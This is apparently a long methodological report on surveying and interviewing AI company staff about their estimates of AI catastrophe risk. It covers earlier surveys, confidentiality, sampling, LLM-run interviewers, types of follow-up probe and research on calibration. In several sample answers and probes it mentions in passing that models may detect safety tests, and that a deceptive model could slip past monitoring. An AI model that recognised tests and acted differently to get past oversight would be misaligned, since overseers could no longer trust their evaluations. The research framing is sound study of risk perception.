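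It's unclear how much of this split would remain in a larger sample. Field and colleagues don't say which participants were recruited by which route. If most of the company researchers came through contacts in AI safety and most of the academics through workshops, the groups could differ even if company and university researchers in general did not. One author devised the codes alone, and Claude sorted the transcripts into positions for the comparison between groups. With only seven current company staff, moving one person to a different category changes the result by 14 percentage points.

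A company can reach its own people more easily. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they used Claude at work. Posts in internal Slack channels brought in 68 of them. The other 64 came from direct messages to 207 people in 20 teams, a response rate of 31%. The response rate for the Slack posts is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw them. Anthropic then held in-depth interviews with the first 53 people to respond.

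This is good evidence that busy technical staff will talk about their work, but weaker evidence that they would talk as freely about whether the company's products might kill people. Some did tell their employer unwelcome things, such as that AI would eventually make them and many others "irrelevant". Anthropic knew who gave each answer. It warns that staff may have exaggerated how much Claude helped them, and recommends collecting data anonymously in future.

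### Earlier surveys of safety researchers

Three surveys have asked people who work on AI safety, or on existential risk more broadly, to estimate the probability of disaster. The 2020 survey's organisers tested their draft in about ten think-aloud calls.

| Survey | Replies | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and governance researchers, August 2020 | 75 of 135 (56%) | existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
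| Researchers on long-term AI risk, May 2021 | 44 of about 117 (38%) | a drastically less valuable future because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |
| Attendees of a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | 59 who agreed to publication | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

Individual answers varied widely around the averages. In 2021, one respondent put the risk at 2% and another at 96%. In 2026, answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

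The 2020 question produced lower estimates than the 2021 question, even though it counted misuse of AI as well as systems that go wrong. The answer format may be part of the reason, since the 2020 respondents chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. The samples also differed. The organiser of the 2021 survey worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers tend to be very pessimistic about AI. So did five of the 27 respondents who named an employer, and their average estimate was 80%. In 2020, only one in 43 worked there. But the MIRI staff can't be the whole explanation, because the 2021 median was still 26% among respondents who named another employer.

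The 2020 organisers did not approach any of the leading AI companies. The 2021 organiser approached OpenAI and DeepMind, and the median estimate among OpenAI staff who replied was 26%. No respondent named DeepMind as their employer. It's hard to say what share of OpenAI's safety researchers took part, because a colleague posted the survey in a Slack channel of 85 people, asked only those who fitted the description to answer, and guessed how many did.

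The 2021 organiser acknowledged that he had publicly argued the risk was high, and that respondents who knew this could have moved their answers towards his. He also checked whether his colleagues at MIRI had been more likely to reply than others. They made up 15% of the people he invited and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. This is somewhat reassuring, but 17 of the 44 respondents didn't name one.

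Those 17 gave an average estimate of 45%, compared with about 37% for people who said where they worked. Perhaps people with alarming views are more careful to hide their affiliation, although a few extra MIRI staff among the 17 would produce the same difference. In the 2020 survey, 32 of the 75 respondents didn't give their affiliation, but some of them may have skipped the question only because it was optional.

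Social pressure can also push estimates down. One person who took the 2020 survey later said they had felt uneasy about giving a high number that might make them or their community look weird. They gave it anyway, in what they remembered as an anonymous survey. But they had noticed that they gave unusually low probabilities of transformative AI within ten years when talking to people who might be put off by high ones. If everyone did this, anonymous surveys would yield higher estimates than public statements do. The evidence for that is mixed. The 2021 survey gave higher estimates than most public ones, but earlier anonymous surveys did not.

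The summit survey has the most obvious selection problem. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, and had given them memos arguing for some of those views before polling them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos, but accepted that there was a real effect. The results also exclude attendees who didn't want their answers published.

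*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. To apply that figure to AI company staff, one would need to know how many respondents worked at the companies and how many people declined to answer.

### Why staff hold back

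The July 2026 letter about slowing automated AI development gives a rough idea of how many staff want anonymity. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on 28 July, when 267 of its 1,134 entries (24%) were anonymous.

An anonymous share of 24% is high for such a safe letter. Fortune (2026) lists the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among those who signed, so many of the anonymous signatories were agreeing with their own bosses. The request was also mild, since *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support work on the tools for a slowdown, not for the slowdown itself. An engineer who thinks their employer has a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe has more to lose from being named than someone who signed this letter. However, some signatories may have stayed anonymous to avoid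 journalists and online abuse, not because they feared their employer. The 24% also leaves out anyone who was too nervous to sign even anonymously.

Only 70 of the 1,134 signatories left a public comment explaining themselves. The people whose numbers get quoted are unusually open, since Hubinger, Nanda and Coxon all signed under their own names.

Contracts are a more concrete restraint. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter, six of them anonymously. The Hill quotes their complaint that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies themselves. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risk. According to Engadget, they also wanted a promise not to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns. An interviewer can't tell from the 2024 letter what a particular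 respondent has signed since, and some respondents may not know either, so it's worth suggesting that they reread their contracts before the interview.

Whistleblower laws probably won't do much to protect interview respondents, because they cover reports to particular people about particular dangers. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, forbids developers of the most capable models to punish or contractually prevent certain disclosures by employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The disclosure must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with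 authority over the employee or the power to deal with the problem. University researchers aren't on that list, and this part of the act doesn't cover most engineers anyway. The consent form should therefore never imply that the law protects the interview, and a lawyer should check the rules in force wherever the respondents live.

Company shares give staff more reason to be cautious. Someone with unvested shares has a financial reason to avoid a dispute with their employer. If the company is about to go public, an employee who describes an unreleased model could be passing on information that affects the share price.

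Most of these problems shrink if the interviewer asks for opinions rather than company facts. At the start, the interviewer can ask respondents not to reveal anything confidential, or anything that would help somebody build a weapon or get around a safeguard. If the reason for an estimate is secret, the interviewer can ask, "Without telling me what it is, does something you can't discuss raise or lower your number, and by how much?" An engineer who says it raises their estimate from 5% to 12% has revealed very little, though even that is best published only as part of a group result. If a respondent reveals a secret anyway, the interviewer should stop the recording, delete the passage and note only that something was deleted.

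### Choosing whom to invite

Safety researchers and other technical staff need separate samples. Suppose a company has 150 safety researchers and 1,850 other technical staff. A random sample of 60 would contain only about four or five safety researchers, which is too few to learn much about them. It's better to draw 30 people from each group and report the groups separately. If 60% of the safety researchers and 20% of the others put some risk at 10% or more, the share among all 60 respondents is 40%. But the estimate for the whole technical staff is 23% ((150 × 60% + 1,850 × 20%) / 2,000), because safety researchers are only 7.5% of it.

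Job titles are a poor guide to which group someone belongs in, since many signatories on akrolsmir's list gave their title as "Member of Technical Staff" or gave none. A short screening question works better, such as "Over the past three months, roughly what share of your time did you spend making models safer or measuring how dangerous they are?" The list is also a poor source for a sample, because 47% of its signatories worked at Anthropic and some were recruiters or salespeople.

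The best source of names is a full staff list, but only the company has one, and a company that helps to recruit may want to know who took part. To prevent this, the company can send the same invitation to randomly selected staff, with a link to a form that an outside researcher controls. The company then knows whom it invited but not who accepted. Respondents should reply from a personal account and device, as employers can often read what staff write on work ones. Snowball recruitment, in which participants suggest other participants, is fine for testing the questions, but it's a poor way to estimate what staff as a whole believe, and colleagues may know who is in the study.

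The researcher also has to decide which companies to include. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes surveying company researchers and collecting conditional pledges to walk out. It includes Alibaba and DeepSeek alongside the American companies, and raises the possibility that Chinese researchers would be less willing or able to take part. A researcher who leaves out Chinese companies should state in the title or abstract that the study covers staff at Western companies.

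Former staff are worth including as a third group. They have less to fear from the company, and a sample of only current staff would miss people like Coxon. But some still hold shares or remain bound by agreements, and their knowledge of the company's models goes out of date within months.

### Keeping, deleting and quoting

Field and colleagues promised participants that they would transcribe each recording within 48 hours, remove identifying details and delete the recording, unless the participant wanted it kept. They would also delete the anonymised transcripts when the research was complete. Participants could skip questions, withdraw or change their answers within the 48 hours, and review their quotations before publication.

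Even so, the protections had gaps. Under the consent script, quotations were to be labelled only with the person's general occupation and type of institution, but an appendix names one doctoral student's university. Each participant also has a fixed number, so a reader can collect everything participant 1 said on half a dozen subjects and try to work out who it was. The researchers recorded the calls on Google Meet and used Claude to classify the anonymised transcripts, although some participants worked at Google and Anthropic. There's no reason to think that anyone at either company looked at the material, but a nervous respondent might have declined to take part if they had known these tools would be used.

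Small teams make it harder to protect people's identities. "A safety researcher at a leading AI company" could describe several hundred people, but adding that the researcher moved from pretraining last year could narrow it to one. A probability can also help identify someone. Anyone who has read Hubinger's post might recognise "above 10% within the next decade" if it appeared beside "leads an alignment team".

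Deleting everything is the safest policy. It also protects participants if a court orders a researcher to hand over transcripts despite a promise of confidentiality. The deletion has to follow a schedule fixed in advance, because destroying a transcript after a court has demanded it is illegal. But deletion conflicts with other parts of the work. Two analysts need time to code each recording separately, and 48 hours may not be enough. Researchers also have to keep each person's estimates for months or years to score them against events and compare them with that person's later answers. The rules below are one reasonable compromise.

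| Decision | Rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the material | An outside researcher, on storage and transcription software that no AI company runs | Slower and dearer transcription |
| Recordings | Delete when both analysts have finished, and within 30 days at most | No later check of hesitations or tone |
| Transcripts | Keep only an anonymised version, and delete it when the analysis ends | Nobody can recode the interviews afterwards |
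| Estimates | Keep them with the exact questions and a brief summary of reasons, under a code that only the respondent knows | People who lose their code drop out of later rounds |
| Quotations | The respondent approves each one, with its label; no fixed participant numbers | Some of the best quotations disappear |
| Small groups | Publish no result for fewer than ten people | No comparison of small teams |

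A code that only the respondent knows lets them return for a second interview without the researcher keeping a list of names. Respondents should make up their own code and store it away from work.

Reviewing quotations gives people a chance to soften what they said. Field and colleagues even let participants adjust their answers, which is fair to them but makes their probability estimates harder to interpret. Someone who says 20% in the interview and asks for 5% two days later may have reconsidered the risk or become nervous about giving the higher number. The interviewer should record both numbers if the respondent allows it, ask why the number changed, and say in advance which one the analysis will use. Respondents should be free to withdraw a number until the researcher can no longer tell whose it is.

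Some companies might want to approve quotations themselves. Researchers should refuse if possible, since respondents would then be speaking to their employer as well as to the interviewer. If researchers have to accept this condition to get access, they should mention it in any report of the results.

### Estimating the effect of refusals

Suppose a researcher invites 200 staff and interviews 60, of whom 30 put the risk of some catastrophe at 10% or more. The share of all 200 who hold this view could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the 140 others agree, to 85%, if they all do, so the researcher can't conclude that half the staff hold it.

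A short form can narrow this range. The researcher sends the 140 people who turned down the interview a single anonymous question about the same risk. Suppose 70 of them answer, and 14 of those put the risk at 10% or more. If the 70 who haven't answered resemble the 70 who have, the share among all 200 is about 29% ((30 + 28) / 200), well below the 50% from the interviews. Without that assumption, the share lies between 22% and 57%. Some of the difference might arise because people can answer a written question differently from a spoken one. To check, the researcher can give the interviewees the same written question before the interview.

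The form can also ask why the person declined. Staff who are too busy may have views similar to those of staff who took part, but staff who don't trust the promise of confidentiality may well be more worried, and staff who find the subject silly are presumably less worried.

At American companies, a researcher can also check how often the July letter's publicly named signatories accept an invitation compared with their colleagues. If half of the named signatories accept but only a tenth of their colleagues do, the interviews contain too many people who want the option of a slowdown, and the researcher should give their answers less weight. The comparison is imperfect because some apparent non-signatories will have signed anonymously.

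## Choosing follow-up questions, and what they add

Suppose an engineer at an AI company answers a well-tested question about the risk of catastrophe by 2035 by saying, "Maybe 5%. The models are getting good at spotting tests, and I'm not convinced our monitoring would catch a bad one." The interviewer could ask about nearly every phrase in that answer, but a one-hour interview leaves time for only a few follow-ups to each question. Which follow-ups are worth asking depends on what each kind of probe tends to bring out and whether a tailored probe works better than a standard one.

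### Six kinds of probe

*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) sorts probes into requests for elaboration, relevance and confirmation. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues, 2025) uses a different scheme that includes clarification, examples and explanations. An interviewer could use these six kinds of probe with the engineer as follows.

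| Probe | What it asks for | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | More detail about something the respondent mentioned | "Can you say more about what the monitoring would miss?" |
| Clarification | The meaning of a word or phrase | "What would a model have to do for you to call it a bad one?" |
| Example | One particular occasion | "Without telling me anything confidential, can you describe a time when a model seemed to spot a test?" |
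| Explanation | A cause or a reason | "Why does that make a catastrophe more likely?" |
| Confirmation | Agreement with the interviewer's reading | "So your main worry is that the tests no longer tell us much. Is that right?" |
| Relevance | A link back to the question | After a digression about job losses: "How does that affect your 5%?" |

The kinds overlap, since asking what a "bad" model would do may well produce an example. But they go wrong in different ways.

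Confirmation probes are quick, but people agree with them too easily. In an experiment by Barari and colleagues, software sorted each answer into a category and asked the respondent whether the category was right. When respondents gave reasons for their view of the economy, they accepted 96% of the categories, but independent coders agreed with only 67%. Respondents also chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, although coders thought it fitted 10–40% of answers. An engineer might similarly accept an interviewer's summary that leaves out much of their argument. Asking "What have I got wrong or left out?" makes it easier to disagree.

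"Why?" can also disappoint. Jacobsen and colleagues had 64 Americans discuss stress caused by technology with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Each person met only one kind of probe, so there were 16 people per kind. The fourth kind, besides clarification, examples and explanations, was a descriptive probe that asked what people had been doing, thinking and feeling. The researchers rated the 1,287 replies for relevance, specificity and clarity, and calculated how informative they were from the rarity of their words. Requests for an example did best overall. Requests for an explanation did worse than requests for an example on all three ratings, and people found them more repetitive than requests for clarification. The four kinds didn't differ in overall informativeness. (The paper's table of averages seems to give explanation probes the highest scores, but this contradicts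 its statistical tests and its discussion, so the rows probably have the wrong labels.)

This is awkward for anyone studying risk estimates, because they most want to know people's reasons. But the result may not apply to safety researchers, who have usually thought about why a model might be dangerous, whereas people often don't know why something stresses them. The chatbot also kept asking for explanations, and people in that group sent about 12 messages each in the first of three conversations, compared with about eight in the example group. The researchers rated every reply separately, so someone who gave one good explanation and then ten poor ones out of fatigue would get a low average. A sensible approach is to ask "why" once and then ask for an example or evidence. Before either question, the interviewer should clarify which event the person means, because a reason is hard to interpret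 without knowing that.

### How an LLM interviewer works

An LLM interviewer needs surprisingly little machinery. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, published the code for one that uses a single model. Before the interviews, the researcher writes a set of instructions, known as a system prompt, which gives the model a role, an outline of topics and some rules for asking questions. Each interview then runs like this:

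1. The model opens with a question that the researcher has worded, so that everyone starts in the same place.
2. The respondent types an answer, and the program adds it to a record of the conversation.
3. The program sends the instructions and the whole record to the model, which writes the next question.
4. The cycle repeats until the model has covered the outline or the respondent wants to stop. The model then writes an agreed code instead of a question, and the program replaces the code with a closing message.

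The model reads the answer and writes a question in a single step, without first picking a type of probe, so the researcher controls the probing mainly through the instructions. Geiecke and Jaravel tell the model to ask open questions, to seek concrete events instead of generalisations, never to suggest an answer, and to ask only one question per message. They found that models didn't follow the last rule consistently. An example in *Dynamic Surveys* (2026) shows both the appeal of tailored probes and this weakness. A respondent complained that a university needed more courses that matched the industry. The model's follow-up led the respondent to identify the courses on AI and language processing as outdated, but it also asked in the same sentence what the university should add.

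A second code closes the interview if the respondent writes something legally or ethically problematic. A study of AI company staff would need a third code that makes the program delete confidential information.

Other designs divide the work into separate steps. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026) describes an interviewer that runs the same small model several times per turn. One run estimates how much the respondent knows, another writes the next question, and a third checks whether that question repeats an earlier one in different words. That check rejected 221 of 3,690 draft questions (6%). The program logs each estimate and rejection, so an analyst can trace what led to a given question. The model's written justifications for its decisions are weaker evidence, because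 they may not have influenced those decisions.

Dividing the interviewer's work among several models can also slow the conversation. *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI* (Chopra and Haaland, 2023) used several cooperating models to ask 381 people why they didn't invest in the stock market. Geiecke and Jaravel report that respondents typically waited about six seconds for each question, while their own design replies almost at once.

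Designers also have to decide when to stop probing. Jacobsen and colleagues let people continue until they typed "goodbye", and 15 of the 64 people said the questions became repetitive. Barari and colleagues allowed one probe per question, while Adeseye and colleagues fixed the whole interview at 16 questions. For a risk estimate, an interviewer could reasonably move on once a probe produces no new reason and nothing that changes what the number means.

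### What follow-ups add to an answer

Barari and colleagues at NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the largest of the controlled experiments. In July 2024, 1,803 American adults used a chat window to answer survey questions about the country's most important problem, the economy, their news sources and their job. The researchers randomly assigned about 600 people to each of three groups: one got no probes, one got confirmation probes, and one got elaboration or relevance probes. The chatbot used a model from the GPT-3 family, which was already old by then. Coders who didn't know which group an answer came from judged its quality.

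On the two opinion questions, elaboration and relevance probes raised the share of answers that contained specifics by about 51 percentage points, and the share that gave an explanation by about 38 points. They made no difference to whether answers were relevant, complete, comprehensible or concise. Relevance had little room to improve, since nearly every answer was relevant before probing.

The pooled figures combine very different results for the two questions. With probing, explanations were about 62 points more common on the question about the most important problem, but only 7–12 points more common on the economy question, depending on whether the analysis adjusts for respondents' characteristics. The survey had already asked the unprobed group for the reasons behind their view of the economy, which probably accounts for much of the difference. If so, a well-worded first question can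 elicit much of what a probe would, and an interviewer who asks "What is the probability, and what are your main reasons?" should expect less from the follow-up.

The average chat lasted six minutes with elaboration and relevance probes and three minutes without them. As nobody received more than four probes, each one added at least 45 seconds on average, including the wait for the chatbot. The first probe also made 2–3% more people drop out. A spoken exchange with an expert would take longer, perhaps two minutes, so 15 probes would take up half of a one-hour interview.

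The chatbot was barely selective about when to probe. It followed up on at least 96% of answers, and on three of the four topics more than 80% of its probes just asked for elaboration. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people give more detail when asked, but weak evidence that the software can identify which answers need it.

NORC's earlier experiment gave a similar result. In *Generative AI Can Enhance Survey Interviews*, Barari, Slowinski and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,200 people to receive probes or not in May 2024. Again, only specificity and explanation improved, and answers given on a phone didn't improve at all. Probes may also fail to improve the answers of staff who reply on a personal phone, so the invitation should suggest using a personal laptop.

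Geiecke and Jaravel report an even larger increase in length. When they asked Americans what makes their lives meaningful, people wrote 142% more words in an AI-led interview than in ordinary text boxes. Trained sociologists judged that the interviews also gave a deeper understanding of people's views. But an interview asks many more questions than a form with a few boxes, so we can't tell from the word count alone whether the choice of questions mattered.

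Sociologists also graded the interviewer, on a scale where 3 was an average human expert working by text chat. Twenty AI-led interviews averaged 2.95. In a later round, text interviews averaged 3.2 for the AI interviewer and 2.8 for human experts, but each average rests on only 16 grades, so the difference could easily be chance. The graders judged how well the interviews were conducted and had no way to check whether the respondents' views were correct.

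### Generated probes against a fixed list

Most of these gains were measured by comparing follow-up questions with none. A researcher interviewing AI company staff can write five good follow-up questions in advance and ask everyone all five, so the more useful comparison is between tailored questions and a fixed list.

The results here are much less impressive. *Automated Interviewer or Augmented Survey?*, a Microsoft study by Cuevas Villalba, Brown and colleagues, randomly assigned 399 people to one of two chatbots with an LLM or to a rule-based chatbot that asked the same follow-ups whatever people said. It found little evidence that the LLM made answers richer or people more engaged, but the LLM clearly improved people's ratings of the experience. Perhaps people enjoy a conversation more when the chatbot seems to have read their answers, even if that doesn't much change what they say.

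*From Prompts to Probes* seems to support the opposite conclusion. It describes an experiment with 151 people that compared probing strategies. Probes that drew on the context of the conversation significantly increased both the number of words and the number of themes in people's answers. Counting themes is a better test than counting words, because a respondent can repeat the same point, but it still doesn't measure quality. An engineer who mentions deception, cyberattacks and pandemics in passing covers more themes than a colleague who carefully explains how a deceptive model could get past a particular safeguard.

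In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) used a stricter outcome measure: whether the follow-ups helped a model predict respondents' choices in 25 moral and social dilemmas. For the 26 people who answered both kinds of follow-up, the model predicted 40.2% of choices correctly from an interview with tailored questions and 39.4% from one with four fixed questions. The difference could easily be chance, and the data rule out an advantage of more than about four percentage points for the tailored questions. Answers to the fixed questions were also somewhat shorter. However, people answered the fixed questions after the dilemmas, which may have affected their answers. Su and colleagues also cite a preregistered market research study in which models built from adaptive AI interviews predicted people's ratings no better than models built from fixed questionnaires.

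The comparison group and the outcome measured explain the disappointing results better than the age of the models does. NORC found large gains with a GPT-3-era model, while Su and colleagues found none with DeepSeek models from 2025 and 2026. Tailored probes do very well when compared with no probes or judged on detail, but their results are ordinary when they are compared with decent fixed probes or judged on whether they help predict what the person will do. Today's best models might choose better questions than any of the models in these experiments did, but showing that would require a comparison with a fixed list.

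For AI company staff, a fixed list also makes missing answers easier to interpret, an advantage that none of these measures capture. If every engineer is asked "What evidence would most change your number?", the researcher learns something when an engineer can't think of any. Otherwise, a missing answer may only mean that the interviewer never asked. The best plan is probably to ask everyone a few fixed questions and then allow one or two tailored ones, with the analyst marking which reasons came from which.

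### What a long interview can miss

The same study by Su and colleagues is the clearest warning against assuming that a rich transcript amounts to understanding the person. An LLM interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, with ten broad questions on psychological subjects, three to five tailored follow-ups and a written summary. The participants then responded to the dilemmas, which had no correct answers. A different LLM, GPT-5, read each transcript and predicted that person's choices.

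| What the model had to go on | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Answers to the ten main questions | 39.5% |
| The same answers and the tailored follow-ups | 40.0% |
| No model: assume that everyone chooses the most popular answer | 40.7% |

An hour of conversation therefore added almost nothing. To find out why, the researchers had another model search the transcripts behind 453 wrong predictions for evidence. For 85% of those predictions, it found nothing that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. A second search, made without knowledge of the choices, covered 782 cases. It found related material in about half of them, but an explicit statement about that kind of situation in only nine. Longer transcripts contained more related material, but predictions based on them were no more accurate.

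The interviews did contain some information about the people. With the tailored follow-ups, the model could identify the self-reported personality type of 25 of the 46 people, compared with 15 without the follow-ups. But people had described their values and habits in general terms, which didn't show what they would do when two values conflicted.

The findings warrant caution because the sample was small, LLMs did both the predicting and the searching, and a perceptive human reader might have done better. Moral dilemmas also differ a lot from probabilities. But an interview about AI risk could easily fail in the same way. An engineer might talk for an hour about deceptive models, careless competitors and weak regulation without the analyst learning whether a clean safety test would move the engineer's estimate from 5% to 4% or to 1%.

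Chopra and Haaland had more success with their interviews about the stock market. Geiecke and Jaravel report that the content of those interviews predicted choices the same people made in a survey eight months later, probably because the interviews and the survey were both about investing. Su and colleagues draw a similar lesson and recommend short scenarios that closely resemble the decision of interest, along with questions about what people have done in the past. Their own fixed follow-ups were somewhat like this, asking about a forced compromise and a broken rule, but they didn't help, so the scenario probably has to be very close to the real decision.

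For a risk estimate, two probes of this kind would be "Suppose the next model passes every deception test you run. What is your number then?" and "When did you last change your number, and what made you change it?" The replies may be only a few words long and would score poorly for richness. (They may also change the respondent's later answers, which is a separate problem.)

### Probing people who know more than the interviewer

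Nearly all participants in these experiments were members of the public discussing everyday subjects such as inflation, stress or saving. The closest large study to interviews with AI researchers is Anthropic (2025), which is separate from the company's survey of its own staff. Anthropic used a tool called Anthropic Interviewer to question 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, about how they used AI at work. Claude drafted an interview plan, human researchers edited it, and Claude interviewed each person for 10–15 minutes. Almost 98% of participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, and 97% felt the conversation had captured their thoughts well.

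Anthropic had no comparison group, so these ratings can't show that the probes added anything. Satisfied respondents can also give inaccurate accounts. About 65% of participants said they mainly worked together with AI instead of handing tasks over to it, but only 47% of tasks in actual conversations with Claude looked like collaboration. The two samples differed, and people may rework Claude's output after the chat, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone was wrong. Social Science Space's *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* (2026) reports that Anthropic later collected nearly 81,000 responses in 70 languages, but without a comparison group, a larger sample still can't show what the follow-ups contributed.

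Experts probably need different probes. Safety researchers often give specifics and reasons without being asked, so "Can you tell me more?" should add less to their answers than it did to the public's. Asking about a gap in their argument could add a lot, but the interviewer has to know the subject well enough to notice it.

Adeseye and colleagues tried to build this kind of adjustment into an LLM interviewer. They interviewed 246 people with work experience about using LLMs at work. After each answer, the model placed the person at one of four levels, from novice to expert, based on their use of technical terms, their accuracy, the depth of their reasoning and their ability to apply it. It then made the next question easier or harder. The interviewer might ask novices what information they would avoid sharing with an LLM at work. It might ask experts to design controls for a company that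 handled confidential information and explain how they would check that they worked.

The model's final rating of people's expertise matched their own rating in 79% of cases and differed by more than one level in only four. Two researchers rated the difficulty of the questions from 1 to 4, and the average rose from 1.4 for novices to 3.6 for experts. This shows that the model followed its instructions, but not that harder questions drew out better answers, because everyone used the adaptive version. Self-ratings are also a poor check on expertise, since people who confidently misuse jargon may overrate themselves and be overrated by the model.

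The model was small enough to run on the researchers' own computers, so no answers went to an outside company. This would suit AI company staff well. The four levels of expertise would be less useful. Almost all staff would count as experts on AI in general, so their level would show only that the interviewer could ask hard questions, not which ones. Expertise also varies by topic, so it would be better to estimate it separately for each step of the respondent's argument. An engineer who trains models, for example, may know a great deal about how abilities grow with computing power but no more than the general public about engineered pandemics.

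Suppose a researcher says, "The safety tests are most of the reason I'm at 5% and not 20%." An interviewer who knows little about the field can ask for more detail about the tests, but one who knows that models often detect tests can ask about the weakest point in the argument: "How much would a clean result count if the model had detected the test?"

An informed question can suggest an idea to the respondent, who might only be repeating the interviewer if they mention test recognition later. The interviewer should therefore ask the open question first, save the informed one until the respondent has run out of reasons, and note in the log when it was asked. An analyst can then separate the reasons respondents gave unprompted from the ones they accepted when the interviewer suggested them.

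A human interviewer can prepare by reading recent safety reports and talking to former staff. For an LLM interviewer, the researcher can put a briefing in the instructions, as Jacobsen and colleagues did with a summary of research on technology and stress. The briefing should cover the main arguments on each side, the tests in current use and their known weaknesses. The researcher should update it before each round of interviews, because the model's own knowledge ends with its training data. Staff will still know things that no briefing contains. When an interviewer, human or LLM, can't make sense of an answer, it's better to say so and ask for an explanation than to acknowledge the answer politely and move on.

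## Asking for reasons, and whether it improves a probability

Follow-up questions reliably get people to say more, but none of the experiments on these questions tested whether fuller reasons came with better probabilities. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had already worked on that problem in *Reasons for Confidence*, where they investigated why people are so often overconfident. In typical earlier studies, people were right about 75% of the time when they put their chance of being right at 90%, and about 80% of the time when they felt certain. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people look mainly for evidence that supports the answer they already favour.

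### Reasons for an answer and reasons against it

In their first experiment, 73 volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. They chose an answer and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. For a second set of questions, before choosing, they also wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option and rated how strong each reason was. They were much less overconfident on the second set, and most of the overconfidence that remained was in answers they gave a probability of 90% or more.

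The second experiment, with 200 people, tested which reasons had helped. After choosing an answer, one group wrote the best reason that supported it, another wrote the best reason that contradicted it, and a third wrote one of each. Only the group that wrote just a contradicting reason became significantly better calibrated, and the improvement was smaller than in the first experiment. Writing just a supporting reason made no difference, presumably because people were already thinking of one. That result also counts against the idea that any extra effort improves calibration.

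It's less clear why writing one reason of each kind had so little effect. Koriat and colleagues noticed that people in this group often wrote a contradicting reason that only qualified the supporting one. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company who put the risk of a catastrophe at 5% because monitoring would catch a dangerous model might offer "monitoring isn't perfect" as the contrary reason. A separate reason would be that a competitor might release a similar model with no monitoring.

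Contrary reasons are also hard to produce. Of the 66 people asked for one, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. And people seem to give little weight to the contrary reasons they do write. In the first experiment, confidence rose with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer (correlation 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason for the rejected one (0.00). Koriat and colleagues suggest that listing contrary reasons lowers people's confidence in general, without making them weigh each reason. A respondent may therefore state a strong objection without changing their probability, so the interviewer should ask how much the objection changes it.

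Psychologists now call this technique "consider the opposite", and it did worse in a test with real forecasts. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers estimated their chances of achieving the goals they had set for their cases. Some also had to give reasons why they might fail, but this didn't improve their calibration. Perhaps they had already thought about the weak points of their cases and had an answer to each.

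AI company staff resemble the lawyers more than the quiz volunteers. They are predicting events that their own work may influence, they have a stake in the outcome, and many have heard the standard objections dozens of times. The case for asking them for contrary reasons is therefore reasonable but not strong. The probe takes perhaps two minutes, and even if it doesn't improve the number's calibration, the analyst learns what the respondent considers the best opposing argument.

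### When explaining a judgement changes it

Reactivity is a change in a judgement caused by having to report or explain it. In a 2011 meta-analysis, the psychologists Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies that compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud slowed people down but made no measurable difference to their accuracy on average. People who were told to describe or explain their thoughts performed better on average.

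Thinking aloud is therefore a fairly safe way to test a question's wording, although it has changed performance in some experiments. Asking "why?" is more likely to alter the belief the interviewer wants to measure. The average improvement from explaining is encouraging, but it comes from tasks where researchers could measure performance, such as puzzles. On other tasks, explaining has made people's judgements worse.

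In the best-known example, *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated brands of strawberry jam. Those who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings than those who simply rated the jams. A second study, of 243 students choosing college courses, had a similar result. JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making* says this is likely because people who look for reasons focus on features that are easy to notice but don't matter much.

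The explanation could also apply to risk estimates, although a forecast can be wrong in a way that a student's preference for a sweeter jam can't. An engineer's 5% might rest on years of watching how models behave, and that experience is hard to put into words. When an interviewer asks for a reason, the engineer may cite an argument they often hear at work and then adjust the number to fit it.

Sports predictions are a closer comparison because they can be checked against outcomes, but the evidence is mixed. Earlier research found that people predicted results more accurately when they went with their gut. Langbehn (2023), in the thesis *No Evidence That Reasoned Analysis Impairs the Accuracy of Sports Forecasts*, tried to replicate this in five experiments and found no advantage for gut feeling, but also no sign that analysis helped.

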